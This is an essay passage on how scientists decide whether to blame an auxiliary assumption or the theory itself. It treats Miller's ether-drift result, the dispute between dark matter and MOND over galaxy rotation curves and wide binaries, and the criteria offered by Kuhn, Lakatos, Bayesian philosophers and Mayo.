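One experimenter, Dayton Miller, kept finding an ether wind. He and Morley had at first confirmed the null result in Cleveland, but Miller came to suspect that heavy stone walls dragged the ether along. He moved the apparatus to higher ground and finally to Mount Wilson in California, at 1,734 metres. In 1925 he announced a drift of about 10 kilometres a second, a third of what a stationary ether implied, and attributed the shortfall to partial dragging.

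Einstein wrote that if Miller was right, relativity would collapse "like a house of cards". Reichenbach thought that only the assumptions about rods would have to change, so even a positive result would have left Duhem's problem of which assumption to give up. Neither trusted the measurement. Einstein doubted that the difference in altitude could matter so much and suggested that uneven temperatures had produced Miller's result. Miller kept observing, at all hours and in four seasons, and in 1933 he announced that he had determined the Earth's absolute motion.

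In 1955, after Miller's death, Robert Shankland and colleagues reanalysed his records and attributed his signal to chance fluctuations and temperature. *The classical ether-drift experiments* (2013), which argues that the signal may be real, quotes their admission that they had failed to establish a direct quantitative link between the fringes and the temperatures in the observing hut.

Thomas Roberts's *An Explanation of Dayton Miller's Anomalous "Ether Drift" Result* (2006) explains how Miller's analysis turned instrument drift into an apparent ether wind. In a typical run, Miller took 16 readings on each of 20 turns of the interferometer. During one published run the fringes wandered by about 6 fringe widths, while the wave he extracted had an amplitude of 0.06. He had averaged the turns, subtracted a straight line for the drift, and averaged the two halves of the circle. This procedure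 removes every variation except those that repeat each half turn or faster. Slow, irregular drift is strongest at low frequencies, so what remains of it is mostly a half-turn wave, the slowest that can survive. An ether wind would produce the same pattern. Miller published no error bars, and Roberts estimated that for this run they were around ten times the size of the wave.

Roberts then separated the drift from anything that depended on direction. He subtracted the first turn's readings from the later ones, which cancels a constant ether signal, and used the differences to reconstruct the drift. He applied this to 67 runs and set aside 14 in which the instrument was too unstable. In the other 53, the drift fitted the data completely, leaving residuals of exactly zero. These zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because both the readings and the fit were rounded to a tenth of a fringe,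 which is larger than the supposed signal. His upper limit on the Earth's speed through the ether is 6 kilometres a second, not far below Miller's value.

Results from better instruments make the case against Miller stronger than that limit alone does. In 1927 K. K. Illingworth used a room at constant temperature and an interferometer that could detect a shift of 0.002 of a fringe, and his data contain no significant variation. Later laser experiments were far more sensitive and also found nothing. Physicists who relied on these steadier instruments had good reason to set Miller's result aside without knowing what had gone wrong, so Roberts is unfair to them when he says that until his own analysis physicists accepted or rejected it mainly according to their prejudices. The full explanation, that Miller's instrument had drifted, took about 80 years to find, longer than the explanation for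 Mercury's perihelion.

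## Why have galaxy rotation curves not settled between dark matter and new gravity?

Physicists could set Miller's ether wind aside because better instruments did not find it, but better instruments have confirmed the anomaly in the rotation of galaxies. Stars and gas in the outer parts of galaxies move too fast to be explained by the gravity of the matter astronomers can see. Most astronomers attribute this to dark matter, which has gravity but gives off no detectable light. Dark matter may turn out to exist, as Neptune did, or not to exist, like Vulcan. A minority thinks the laws of motion or gravity change where accelerations are very small. The dispute has lasted for more than forty years, largely because the modified law works best for single galaxies and dark matter works best for everything larger.

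### From orbital speed to mass

A star on a circular orbit of radius r at speed v accelerates towards the centre at v²/r. In Newton's theory this equals GM/r², where G is the gravitational constant and M is the mass inside the orbit, so

v = √(GM/r)

The Sun has nearly all the mass in the solar system, so M is almost the same for every planet and the speeds fall with distance. Neptune is 30 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and it moves at 5.4 kilometres a second, while the Earth moves at 30. A spiral galaxy also has most of its light near the centre, so beyond the bright part M should hardly grow and the speed should fall in the same way.

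A rotation curve plots the speed of a galaxy's gas against distance from the galaxy's centre. Astronomers measure the speed from the Doppler shift of the gas's light or radio waves. In 1970 Vera Rubin and Kent Ford published a curve for the Andromeda galaxy. According to the review *Rotation Curves of Spiral Galaxies*, they used 67 clouds of glowing hydrogen and found that the enclosed mass was still rising at the outermost cloud, 24 kiloparsecs (about 78,000 light years) from the centre. But they drew no conclusion about unseen matter. *How Dark Matter Came to Matter* (2017) quotes their remark that how to extend the curve beyond the last point was a "matter of taste".

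Radio astronomers could measure rotation further out, because cold hydrogen extends well beyond the visible stars. In the early 1970s, Morton Roberts and his collaborators reported flat curves, in which the speed stays about constant. *A History of Dark Matter* (2016) recounts that Albert Bosma published curves for 25 galaxies in 1978, and most were flat as far as he could measure. A few months later, Rubin, Ford and Thonnard reported roughly flat curves for ten bright spirals, out to as much as 50 kiloparsecs, in *Extended Rotation Curves of High-Luminosity Spiral Galaxies. IV*. They credited Roberts with first drawing attention to flat curves. Bosma writes in *Dark Matter in Galaxies* that Roberts otherwise got this credit "only sparingly".

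If v is constant, the mass inside the orbit has to grow in proportion to the distance:

M = v²r/G

In 1979 Rubin suggested in *Rotation curves of high-luminosity spiral galaxies* that the Milky Way's curve, by analogy with the others, stays flat out to about 60 kiloparsecs at close to the Sun's orbital speed. Take that speed as 220 kilometres a second. In units of kiloparsecs, kilometres a second and solar masses, G is 4.30 × 10⁻⁶, which gives

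M = 220² × 60 / (4.30 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 6.8 × 10¹¹ solar masses

Rubin's own figure for the Galaxy's mass was about 7 × 10¹¹ solar masses. Modern estimates put its stars and gas at about 0.7 × 10¹¹, so roughly nine-tenths of the mass would be unseen. With the stars and gas alone, the speed at 60 kiloparsecs would be about 71 kilometres a second. Later measurements put the outer speed somewhat below 220 kilometres a second, which reduces the unseen share but leaves it large.

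The calculation assumes that Newton's law holds over distances hundreds of millions of times greater than Neptune's distance from the Sun. If the law fails there, the 6 × 10¹¹ solar masses of unseen matter may not exist.

### Evidence for unseen matter

Astronomers had a similar problem with clusters of galaxies decades earlier. In 1933 Fritz Zwicky found that the galaxies in the Coma cluster move too fast for the gravity of their visible matter to hold them together, and he attributed the extra gravity to "dark matter" (a term that researchers have since borrowed for what feature dictionaries miss). X-ray telescopes later showed that clusters contain more hot gas than stars, but the gas and stars together still have far too little mass.

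The best-known evidence comes from the Bullet Cluster, two galaxy clusters that collided at more than 2,500 kilometres a second. The galaxies passed through almost untouched, but the two gas clouds ran into each other and slowed down, so the gas is now between the two groups of galaxies. The gas holds most of the ordinary matter, about 96% in the model from *On the residual missing mass of the Bullet Cluster* (Famaey, 2026).

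Mass bends light, so astronomers can map mass from the distorted images of galaxies behind it, a method called gravitational lensing. In 2006 Douglas Clowe and colleagues used this method to find that most of the mass in the Bullet Cluster, a pair of galaxy clusters that collided, lies around the galaxies rather than the gas. Dark matter would be there if its particles hardly collide with one another or with gas. But the map does not show what the unseen matter is, because anything that can pass through such a collision, including burnt-out stars, would end up in the same place.

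The radiation that Penzias and Wilson discovered provides a different kind of evidence. For about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, gravity pulled ordinary matter into dense regions while the pressure of light pushed it out, which created sound waves. Dark matter would have been subject to the gravity but not the pressure, so the two kinds of matter affect the pattern of warm and cool spots in the radiation differently. The measured pattern implies about five times as much dark matter as ordinary matter.

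Galaxies also seem to have needed dark matter to form. When the radiation was released, the density of ordinary matter varied by only about one part in 100,000. The universe has since stretched by a factor of about 1,100, and small density differences grow at most roughly in proportion to that stretching. Without dark matter, they would have reached only about 1% by now, but galaxies are far denser than their surroundings. Dark matter could have started to clump earlier because light did not push it apart, and ordinary matter could then have fallen into the clumps.

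None of these results relies on rotation curves, so they are independent checks. Astronomers have also recently found galaxies that seem to lack dark matter. Quanta Magazine's *Triplet of ‘Ghostly’ Galaxies Hints at What Dark Matter Is — and Isn’t* (2026) describes three dim galaxies, DF2, DF4 and DF9, whose stars move slowly enough for ordinary matter to account for nearly all their mass. They may have formed from gas that a collision separated from its dark matter. A new law of gravity should apply to every galaxy, so these exceptions are a problem for it. They may not rule it out, because in the leading alternative theory a massive neighbour can weaken the extra gravity, by an amount that depends on the distances between the galaxies.

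### Milgrom's law and the regularity of galaxies

The leading alternative is modified Newtonian dynamics, or MOND, which the Israeli physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed in 1983. It adds one constant to physics, an acceleration a₀ of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared, roughly a hundred-billionth of the gravity at the Earth's surface. Let g_N be the acceleration that Newton's law gives for the visible matter. Where g_N is much larger than a₀, the true acceleration g equals g_N. Where it is much smaller,

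g = √(g_N a₀)

Flat rotation curves follow in three steps:

1. Far from the centre of a galaxy of mass M, g_N = GM/r², so g = √(GMa₀)/r.
2. For a circular orbit, g = v²/r.
3. Setting these equal, the r cancels and v⁴ = GMa₀.

The speed no longer depends on distance, only on the mass of ordinary matter. For the Milky Way's stars and gas, a full version of the formula gives about 190 kilometres a second at 60 kiloparsecs, compared with 71 under Newton's law.

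Milgrom chose his law to produce flat curves, so they are not evidence for it, but the law had other consequences. Astronomers had known since 1977 that brighter spirals rotate faster. Under Milgrom's law, the fourth power of the speed should be proportional to the total ordinary mass, whatever the galaxy's size or brightness. When astronomers later added the mass of the gas to that of the stars, they found this relation with very little scatter. Milgrom also predicted that galaxies with thinly spread stars, where gravity is weak throughout, would show a large discrepancy even near their centres. Astronomers had good rotation curves for few such galaxies in 1983, and later observations confirmed the prediction.

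The most striking result came from McGaugh, Lelli and Schombert (2016), in *The Radial Acceleration Relation in Rotationally Supported Galaxies*. They took 153 galaxies, from some of the largest known to very small ones, and calculated two accelerations at 2,693 points. One came from the rotation speeds. The other, g_bar, was what Newton's law gives for the stars and gas. Earlier researchers had often adjusted the conversion from starlight to mass for each galaxy, but McGaugh and colleagues used a single value for all discs and another for the central bulges. The two accelerations followed one curve:

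g_obs = g_bar / (1 − exp(−√(g_bar/a₀)))

The curve has only one adjustable number, and its best-fit value, 1.20 × 10⁻¹⁰ m/s², is MOND's constant. According to *One Law To Rule Them All* (2016), gas in the inner parts of small galaxies falls on the same curve as gas in the outer parts of large ones.

The points scatter around the curve by about 35%. McGaugh and colleagues estimated that known errors, including those in the galaxies' distances and tilts, would by themselves produce a scatter of about 32%. Desmond (2023), in *The underlying radial acceleration relation*, fitted the errors and the relation together and found that a scatter of only about 8% comes from the galaxies themselves, provided the error estimates are reliable. Overlooked random errors could not easily have produced so small a scatter, because they would make the relation look more scattered than it is.

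Such a relation is compatible with dark matter but does not obviously follow from it. An astronomer who fits a separate dark matter halo to each galaxy can adjust at least two numbers per galaxy, which gives some of the freedom that epicycles gave. Using one constant for all 153 galaxies is much more restrictive.

Supporters of dark matter reply that the regularity comes from the way galaxies form. Keller and Wadsley (2016), in *ΛCDM is Consistent with SPARC Radial Acceleration Relation*, examined 32 simulated galaxies that formed with dark matter and ordinary gravity. These matched the relation with less scatter than the real data. This shows that the relation does not require a new law. But most of the scatter in the real data is measurement error, so the simulations should be compared with Desmond's 8%. The simulations also matched a relation that astronomers already knew, whereas Milgrom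 had published his law 33 years earlier.

Simulations of this kind depend on feedback, the energy from exploding stars and black holes that drives gas around a galaxy. McGaugh, now one of MOND's best-known defenders, writes in Triton Station's *Why the search for particle dark matter is really hopeless, part 2* (2026) that no current dark matter model explains the pattern naturally. He acknowledges that most of the field expects better simulations of feedback to do so.

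### The missing particle

Physicists have searched for dark matter particles with increasingly sensitive detectors since the 1980s. The LUX-ZEPLIN experiment in South Dakota monitors several tonnes of liquid xenon deep underground for flashes of light from a particle striking an atom. Its results published in 2025 showed no sign of dark matter, and no other direct search has produced a detection that physicists generally accept.

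How much the failed searches count against dark matter depends on what they could have found. Astronomers could look for Vulcan in a small part of the sky, and they knew roughly how heavy it had to be. Dark matter particles could have almost any mass, and they might affect ordinary matter only through gravity, in which case these detectors would never register them. The failures have ruled out many versions of the heavy, weakly interacting particles that physicists once thought most likely, but no foreseeable series of failures could rule out unseen matter altogether. MOND's supporters can fairly complain about this, but the evidence from lensing and the early universe does not depend on which particle dark matter is made of.

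### The missing mass that MOND still needs

MOND has a missing-mass problem of its own in galaxy clusters. In *Modified Newtonian Dynamics and galaxy clusters*, Combes (2026) studied 106 clusters and found that they need 4 to 10 times less mass in MOND than in Newton's theory, but still more than astronomers can see. She examined whether the missing mass could be ordinary matter that does not shine, such as dead stars or very cold, dense clouds of gas.

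In the Bullet Cluster, the location of MOND's shortfall is a problem as well as its size, because the missing mass has to be centred on the galaxies. Famaey, who works on MOND, calculated how much lensing the visible matter should produce under it. Within 300 kiloparsecs of the brightest galaxy in each half of the cluster, the observed lensing corresponds to 7.5 to 8 times the ordinary mass, but MOND gave only 2.8 times in one half and 3.3 times in the other. Even when he doubled the mass of every galaxy, which made them unrealistically heavy, the predicted lensing was much too weak. To match the observations, he had to add about as much unseen mass as the cluster has ordinary matter.

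In *Baryonic mass budgets in the central regions of the Bullet Cluster*, Zhang, Haghi and colleagues (2026) propose that dead stars supply this mass. The cluster's gas is rich in heavy elements, which suggests that many massive stars formed there and left neutron stars and black holes behind. They estimated the mass of these remnants in two ways, and for each of the cluster's three cores, the mass MOND requires fell between the two estimates. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown the remnants would be in the right places.

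The two papers start from different lensing measurements. For the smaller half of the cluster, Zhang and colleagues quote a Newtonian mass of 0.87 × 10¹⁴ solar masses within 250 kiloparsecs, while Famaey uses about 2.3 × 10¹⁴ within 300. The larger radius explains only a small part of that difference. Astronomers must therefore agree on how strong the lensing is before they can say whether dead stars supply enough mass. The new result could at most remove one argument for dark matter, although *A New Study into Dark Matter in the Bullet Cluster* (Williams, 2026) reported that it could disprove dark matter's existence.

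For nearby clusters, *Revisiting the missing mass problem in MOND for nearby galaxy clusters* (2026) calculates that stars, remnants and gas supply at least 88% of the mass MOND needs. If other astronomers confirm that clusters contain so many remnants, MOND's oldest problem, the missing mass in clusters, will become much smaller. The estimate does have independent support, because it rests on a theory of star formation that astronomers developed without MOND in mind.

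The early universe is harder for MOND to explain, because Milgrom's original formula does not describe light or an expanding universe. In 2021 Constantinos Skordis and Tom Złośnik published a relativistic version that reproduces the pattern in the cosmic microwave background by adding a field that behaves in the early universe much as dark matter would. It is therefore difficult to say whether their theory changes the law of gravity or adds something new to the universe.

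### Wide binary stars

Astronomers can also test MOND where dark matter should make no difference. A wide binary is a pair of stars that orbit each other thousands of astronomical units apart. The Sun's gravity falls to a₀ at about 7,000 astronomical units, so MOND should affect such pairs. Dark matter would add only about one part in 100,000 to their mass, according to *High-Precision Differential Radial Velocities of C3PO Wide Binaries* (2025). The Galaxy's pull limits MOND's effect, but the stars should still orbit about 20% faster than under Newtonian gravity.

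One orbit takes around a million years, so astronomers see each pair at only one point in its orbit and have to compare many pairs. The European satellite Gaia has measured thousands. *Estimator forensics for the wide-binary gravity test* (2026) cites conflicting results from the same Gaia catalogue. Some favour an anomaly, by up to about 5 standard errors, and one favours Newton by 19. Chance cannot explain a disagreement that large, so at least one side must have made a systematic mistake.

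Hidden third stars are a likely source of error. If one star in a pair has a faint close companion, the companion's pull adds to its speed, which looks like extra gravity. Cookson, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *A Quality Framework for Testing Gravity with Wide Binaries*, removed doubtful pairs and found no 20% increase. In their cleanest sample, Newton's law was up to 1,500 times as likely as MOND.

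Chae and Yoon (2026), in *Revisiting Data Quality Control and Multiple-star Modeling in Wide Binary Gravity Tests*, objected that this sample had only 61 pairs in the range where MOND matters. They also argued that one quality check was biased. It discards pairs when the ratio of their speed to the Newtonian value is too uncertain. When Chae and Yoon applied it to simulated pairs that obeyed Newton's law, the typical ratio fell at wide separations instead of staying level, so the check could hide a real increase. With about eight times as many pairs, they found an anomaly of more than 3 standard errors.

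More recent work adds the stars' speed along the line of sight, which lets astronomers reconstruct individual orbits. *Orbital Parameters for 65 Wide Binary Systems* (Pasquini, Saglia and colleagues, 2026) found Newtonian orbits for 65 of 70 pairs. Four of the other five had probably separated, and the fifth was probably two young stars that travel together without orbiting each other. *On the Proper 3D Modeling of Orbits in Wide Binary Gravity Tests* (Chae, Park and Yoon, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion from 36 pairs, estimating their speeds at about 29% above the Newtonian prediction. S. M. Saad and Y.-S. Ting had found the same 36 pairs consistent with Newtonian gravity. Chae and colleagues attribute that result to a coding error or exaggerated uncertainties.

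The stars HD 189739 and HD 189760 move too fast relative to each other for any Newtonian orbit. Pasquini and colleagues think the pair is probably no longer bound, while Chae and colleagues think it is still bound and therefore evidence for stronger gravity. This is Duhem's problem again, because the test of gravity depends on the auxiliary assumption that the two stars orbit each other. Astronomers who exclude every pair that Newton's law cannot hold together will tend to confirm that law, but if they include pairs that are no longer bound, they will tend to find an anomaly.

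The remaining pairs help to avoid this circularity. If gravity were stronger by the amount MOND predicts, most pairs would still look bound under Newton's law but would move faster on average. The speeds of Pasquini and colleagues' 28 low-acceleration pairs matched Newton's theory to within about 5%. The sample is small, but for now this is the better evidence, and it favours Newton. On 2 December 2026 the European Space Agency released a new Gaia catalogue based on 66 months of observations (CNRS, *Gaia DR4*, 2026). *Estimator forensics* had set out its method of analysis in advance, so that nobody could adjust it after seeing the data.

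### Saturn and the first galaxies

A new law that explains galaxies also has to hold in the solar system, where Hall's law for Mercury failed because it didn't fit the Moon's motion. MOND predicts a small anomaly in Saturn's orbit, but radio tracking of the Cassini spacecraft measured that orbit very precisely and showed no sign of it. An analysis cited by Cookson and colleagues combined this result with rotation curves and found that the classical form of MOND fails by 8.7 standard errors as the main explanation of the missing gravity.

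The conflict is over how quickly MOND gives way to Newton's law as gravity gets stronger. Rotation curves favour a gradual change. Zhang and colleagues use a common gradual formula for the Bullet Cluster, and under strong gravity it leaves an extra acceleration of about a₀. That would be less than two millionths of the Sun's pull on Saturn, but Cassini's data exclude it. MOND's supporters could choose a more abrupt formula, or change the law of motion instead of the law of gravity. Either change would need its own test, because a formula adjusted whenever the data require it would lose the simplicity that made MOND attractive.

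The first galaxies have so far been a less decisive test. The James Webb Space Telescope has found more bright galaxies from the first 300 million years after the Big Bang than most astronomers expected. Robert Sanders predicted in 1998 that large galaxies would form early under MOND. But a young galaxy can be bright because it forms stars quickly rather than because it is massive, so the observations do not yet require a change to the theory of gravity.

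### Judging the case before it is over

| Scale | Dark matter | MOND |
|---|---|---|
| Solar system | no noticeable effect expected or seen | classical form conflicts with Saturn's orbit |
| Wide binaries | no noticeable effect expected | expected speed increase in dispute |
| Single galaxies | simulations can match the regularity | predicted the regularity |
| Clusters | accounts for motions and lensing | needs less unseen mass, but still some |
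| Early universe | accounts for the microwave background and the growth of galaxies | needs an extra field |

People who think a theory should above all predict results in advance will be impressed by MOND's record with galaxies, while those who think it should explain many kinds of observation with the same assumption will prefer dark matter. Both standards are reasonable, and they did not conflict in the case of Neptune, because the planet was where Le Verrier predicted and also explained the errors in Uranus's motion. Even the people who measured the rotation curves did not all agree on what they meant. *Particle Dark Matter in the 1980s and 1990s* (2026), a history by a physicist who took part, recalls that Rubin thought little of particle dark matter and had more sympathy for MOND.

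Astronomers have no agreed way to weigh the evidence for dark matter from the Bullet Cluster and the microwave background against the evidence for MOND from the relation that McGaugh and colleagues found. If either theory turns out to be right, historians will probably say that the evidence already available for it should have settled the question.

Present evidence favors some kind of unseen component, because even MOND seems to need one in galaxy clusters and in the early universe. The case for MOND as a complete replacement for dark matter is therefore weak, but there is a much stronger case that its formula captures something real about galaxies. That could hold even if MOND is wrong about gravity, much as Kepler's laws held even though he was wrong about the Sun's force.

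Lahav and Massimi wrote in 2014 that it would be hard to choose between dark matter and new gravity until someone detects dark matter directly. A detection would settle whether the particles exist, but it would not by itself explain why visible matter predicts the rotation of galaxies so well. It also would not strictly refute MOND. Zhang and colleagues point to a hybrid theory in which MOND governs galaxies and a light, unseen type of neutrino supplies the missing mass in clusters.

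## Which criteria separate a repairable theory from a broken one?

Supporters of dark matter and supporters of MOND mostly accept the same data, but they disagree about what should count in a theory's favour. Duhem left such questions to good sense. Later philosophers proposed definite criteria, and the cases of Uranus, Mercury, the epicycles, the ether and the galaxies are a good test of them. Every criterion misleads in at least one case, but several would have helped scientists before they knew the outcome.

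### Anomalies and crises

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", in which they work within a paradigm (a theory together with its methods, instruments and standards) and treat unexplained results as puzzles. When a puzzle goes unsolved, colleagues blame the scientist rather than the paradigm. But anomalies can build up until scientists lose confidence in the paradigm, and in the resulting crisis they look for a new one. Kuhn thought a common symptom of crisis was a theory splitting into many competing versions.

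That describes the ether theory around 1900 fairly well. It does not describe Ptolemaic astronomy before Copernicus, in which Gingerich found no crisis. Nor does it describe Newtonian astronomy before 1915, when Newcomb put Hall's correction into his tables and carried on. Scientists can also lose confidence in a sound theory, as Clairaut did when an error in his own calculation made him ready to change the law of gravity.

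Lahav and Massimi point out that Kuhn left open how many anomalies it takes to overturn a paradigm. Probably no number would work as a threshold. Astronomers knew of several unexplained motions in 1900, but only Mercury's required a new theory of gravity.

Kuhn also held that paradigms are "incommensurable", meaning there is no common standard for comparing them. The dispute over galaxies lends him some support, but Einstein and the Newtonians agreed on the size of Mercury's anomaly and on what would count as explaining it. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend accepted incommensurability but rejected Kuhn's view that science alternates between quiet periods and revolutions. In Lakatos and Musgrave's collection *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), he argued that routine work and fundamental criticism go on at the same time. Both were under way in June 1915, when Freundlich was testing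 a Newtonian explanation of Mercury's advance while his colleague Einstein was working to replace Newton's theory.

### Progress and degeneration

Imre Lakatos wanted to judge theories by their record instead of by scientists' confidence in them. He assessed whole research programmes, which are sequences of theories with a common hard core. In Newton's programme, the hard core was the laws of motion and gravitation. Around it is a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions, such as the list of planets, and scientists change these when a prediction fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), a programme is progressive if it meets two conditions:

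1. Each new version predicts something that earlier versions and rival programmes did not.
2. At least some of these predictions come true.

Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its modifications predict new facts and some of those predictions are confirmed. Otherwise it is degenerating. The Newtonian programme progressed when Le Verrier predicted Neptune and observers found it, but not when he predicted Vulcan, which was never confirmed.

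Lakatos illustrated the need for new predictions with a thread that should break under any weight over one pound but holds a two-pound weight. One could suppose that a hidden magnet is pulling the weight up, that the thread is stronger when damp, or that the scales are wrong. One could also call the thread a "superthread" that never breaks. All four proposals remove the contradiction, but the last only renames the problem and, unlike the others, leaves nothing to check.

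Lakatos did not want scientists to drop a theory at the first failure. If the Earth moves around the Sun, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over the year. Nobody detected this shift until 1838, almost three centuries after Copernicus published his theory. Astronomers who had given up the theory because the shift was undetected would have been wrong.

At first Lakatos counted only previously unknown facts as new. By that standard Einstein got no credit for explaining Mercury's advance, which astronomers had known about for over 50 years. Elie Zahar therefore proposed that a known fact should count if the theory was not designed to explain it. This gives the right answer for Mercury, but it makes a theory's merits depend on what its inventor had in mind. A simpler test is whether anyone used the fact to set an adjustable quantity. Hall used Mercury's advance to set his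 exponent, whereas Einstein had nothing to adjust.

A record of progress can still mislead. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, judged that the programme explaining IQ differences between groups by environment was degenerating compared with the one explaining them by heredity. The environmental programme took the lead in 1987, when James Flynn reported large IQ differences between generations. Heredity could not explain these differences, because the higher scorers were the children and grandchildren of the lower scorers.

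Lakatos also admitted that a brilliant group with enough money for "a few well-planned tests" might advance any programme, however fantastic. A programme's success therefore depends partly on the talent and money it attracts, so a neglected rival may look worse than it is.

Lakatos first applied the idea of degeneration to philosophy. Rudolf Carnap had set out to show how facts can partly confirm a scientific theory, and he ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. He solved many problems, but Lakatos thought that many of them had arisen only from Carnap's own approach. Researchers who repair feature dictionaries can likewise ask whether they are solving a problem about neural networks or one that arises only from using dictionaries.

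### Putting numbers on blame

Bayesian philosophers use probability to decide which assumption to blame when a prediction fails. They start with a degree of belief in each assumption and update it using Bayes' theorem. In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling used this method to argue that scientists can be right to blame an auxiliary assumption and keep their theory.

Suppose a theory T has a probability of 0.9, and the assumption A that no unlisted body is acting has a probability of 0.6. The two are independent. Observers find a residual that is impossible if T and A are both true and has a probability of 0.05 otherwise. The calculation goes as follows:

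1. Multiply the probabilities of T and A to get the starting probability of each combination. For example, T is true and A false with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.
2. Multiply each result by the probability of the residual under that combination, which is 0 or 0.05.
3. Divide by the total, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

Observers then search for the body with a method that would find it nine times in ten, and they find nothing. We multiply the probabilities of the two combinations in which A is false by 0.1, the chance of missing a body that exists, and repeat the last step.

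| | At the start | After the residual | After the failed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| T and A both true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| T false, A true | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| T and A both false | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The residual lowers the probability of the theory, T, only from 0.9 to 0.78, but lowers that of A from 0.6 to 0.13. After the failed search, the probability of T falls to 0.36 and that of A returns to 0.6. An astronomer with these beliefs would be right to look for a planet first and to doubt Newton's law only after the search failed.

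The figure of 0.05 makes no difference, because it cancels in the last step. Other inputs matter a great deal:

| Change to the example | T after the residual | T after the failed search |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| T starts at 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| the search would find the body only half the time | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| there is a 10% chance of another overlooked cause that T allows | 0.81 | 0.58 |
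| the residual is 50 times less likely if T is false and A is true | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The last row uses Dorling's numbers for the Moon's slow acceleration, as reported in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* (Mayo, 1997). T was Newton's theory, and A was the assumption that tidal friction is too weak to matter. Dorling thought that astronomers could hardly have expected an acceleration of the observed size if Newton was wrong and friction negligible. The residual therefore lowers the probability of T only from 0.9 to 0.897, while the probability of A drops to 0.003. Even the failed search in the example would then lower the probability of T only a little. But T stays probable because Dorling assumed that no plausible rival to Newton's theory would make the residual likely. For Mercury there was such a rival, though nobody had thought of it yet.

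Michael Strevens objected in *The Bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) that the standard solution begs the question against people who think that Duhem's problem has no solution. His alternative isolates the effect of learning that T and A are not both true. The new probability of T is then

P(T) × (1 − P(A given T)) / (1 − P(T) × P(A given T))

With the example's numbers, this is 0.9 × 0.4 / 0.46, or 0.78 again. The results match because the residual was equally likely under the three remaining combinations. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares the two approaches and prefers Dorling's. Strevens's formula needs fewer numbers, but it leaves out how well each explanation fits the residual's size and shape, and one may fit much better than another.

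The same method shows why Neptune's position mattered. If the search had merely found some unlisted body, the probability of T would have returned to 0.9. But suppose there is an even chance of finding the body within a degree of the predicted longitude if T is true, and that the body is equally likely to be at any longitude if T is false. The chance of finding it that close if T is false is then 2 in 360, so the success would raise the probability of T above 0.99. Gershman (2019) notes that psychologists often treat protecting a belief with auxiliary assumptions as a flaw in reasoning, and cites Neptune as evidence that it can also lead to discoveries.

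"T is false" covers every alternative to T, including general relativity, which puts Neptune in practically the same place as Newton's theory does. The discovery of Neptune was strong evidence against theories that would have put the planet elsewhere, but it did not favour Newton's theory over general relativity, which nobody could have taken into account in 1846.

### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that Bayesian calculations describe what someone believes without showing where the fault lies. If we swap the starting probabilities of T and A in the example above, the same residual lowers the probability of T to 0.13 and leaves that of A at 0.78, and the calculation is just as correct.

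Mayo argues that scientists should test the auxiliary assumption directly, whatever they think of the theory. A hypothesis passes a severe test only if the result fits it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the hypothesis were false. Mayo accepts Duhem's comparison of the physicist to a doctor but points out that a doctor can test for a throat infection without first listing every other possible cause of the symptoms.

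Her main example is the solar eclipse of 1919, when astronomers found that the Sun bends starlight by about the amount Einstein had predicted, twice the Newtonian value. Several physicists tried to save Newton's law by proposing other causes, including Oliver Lodge, who believed that the ether allowed him to communicate with his dead son. If strong belief in Newton's physics were enough to shift the blame, Lodge would have been justified in blaming almost anything else. Physicists spent about three years checking the proposals. Anderson suggested that the Moon's shadow had cooled the air, which then bent the light like a lens. Others showed that this would have required a much larger drop in temperature than observers had recorded.

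Einstein's supporters also had an unfavourable result to explain. One set of photographs, taken at Sobral in Brazil, gave roughly the Newtonian value. Arthur Eddington and others rejected it because the Sun's heat had distorted a mirror and changed the focus, and nobody knew the size of that change precisely enough for the analysis. Mayo argues that the rejection was legitimate because the objection concerned the instrument and would have applied whichever theory the photographs had favoured. Newton's defenders had a strong motive to dispute the objection but found no grounds for doing so.

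Severity also explains what is wrong with searching until something fits. Suppose a researcher expects a chemical to cause lung cancer, finds no sign of it, and looks for other harms. If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the researcher tests for 20 unrelated harms, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 18%. A repair found by trying many candidates is suspect for the same reason.

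Galle's observation was a severe test of the claim that there was a planet, because he was unlikely to find an uncharted moving body so close to the predicted place by luck. Severity is much harder to judge for a whole theory of gravity, because how a test would have turned out if Newton's theory were false depends on what would have been true instead. For two centuries, Newton's theory passed tests that general relativity would have passed too. Mayo's method is therefore best for checking repairs one at a time.

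### The criteria against the cases

The five questions below draw on all these proposals. The answers are those that scientists could have given at the date shown.

| Case | Patterned residual? | Repair passed an independent check? | Flexibility grew? | Repairs conflict? | Rival that keeps the old successes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranus, late 1846 | yes | yes, observers saw Neptune | no | no | no |
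| Mercury, June 1915 | yes | no | slightly | yes, Hall's law failed for the Moon | not yet |
| Epicycles, about 1610 | yes, for Mars | no | no | yes, Mars's distances and directions | yes |
| Ether, about 1910 | yes | yes, the electron's mass | yes | not after 1904 | yes |
| Dark matter, 2026 | yes | yes, lensing, but no particle | yes, in models of single galaxies | no | only for single galaxies |
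| Where the criterion misleads | Pioneer, Miller's ether wind | Fresnel's ether | epicycles, the neutrino | Bohr's atom | Mercury before 1915 |

A pattern in a residual is evidence against random noise, but it does not show whether the theory is repairable or broken, since every residual in the table has a pattern. The instrument may also have produced the pattern, as it did for Pioneer and Miller.

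Independent checks are more useful, but false theories can pass them. Fizeau's experiment confirmed Fresnel's formula for how much moving water drags light, but not his explanation, which relied on an ether that does not exist. Relativity also implies the formula. Scientists should therefore ask which part of a theory the successful prediction depended on.

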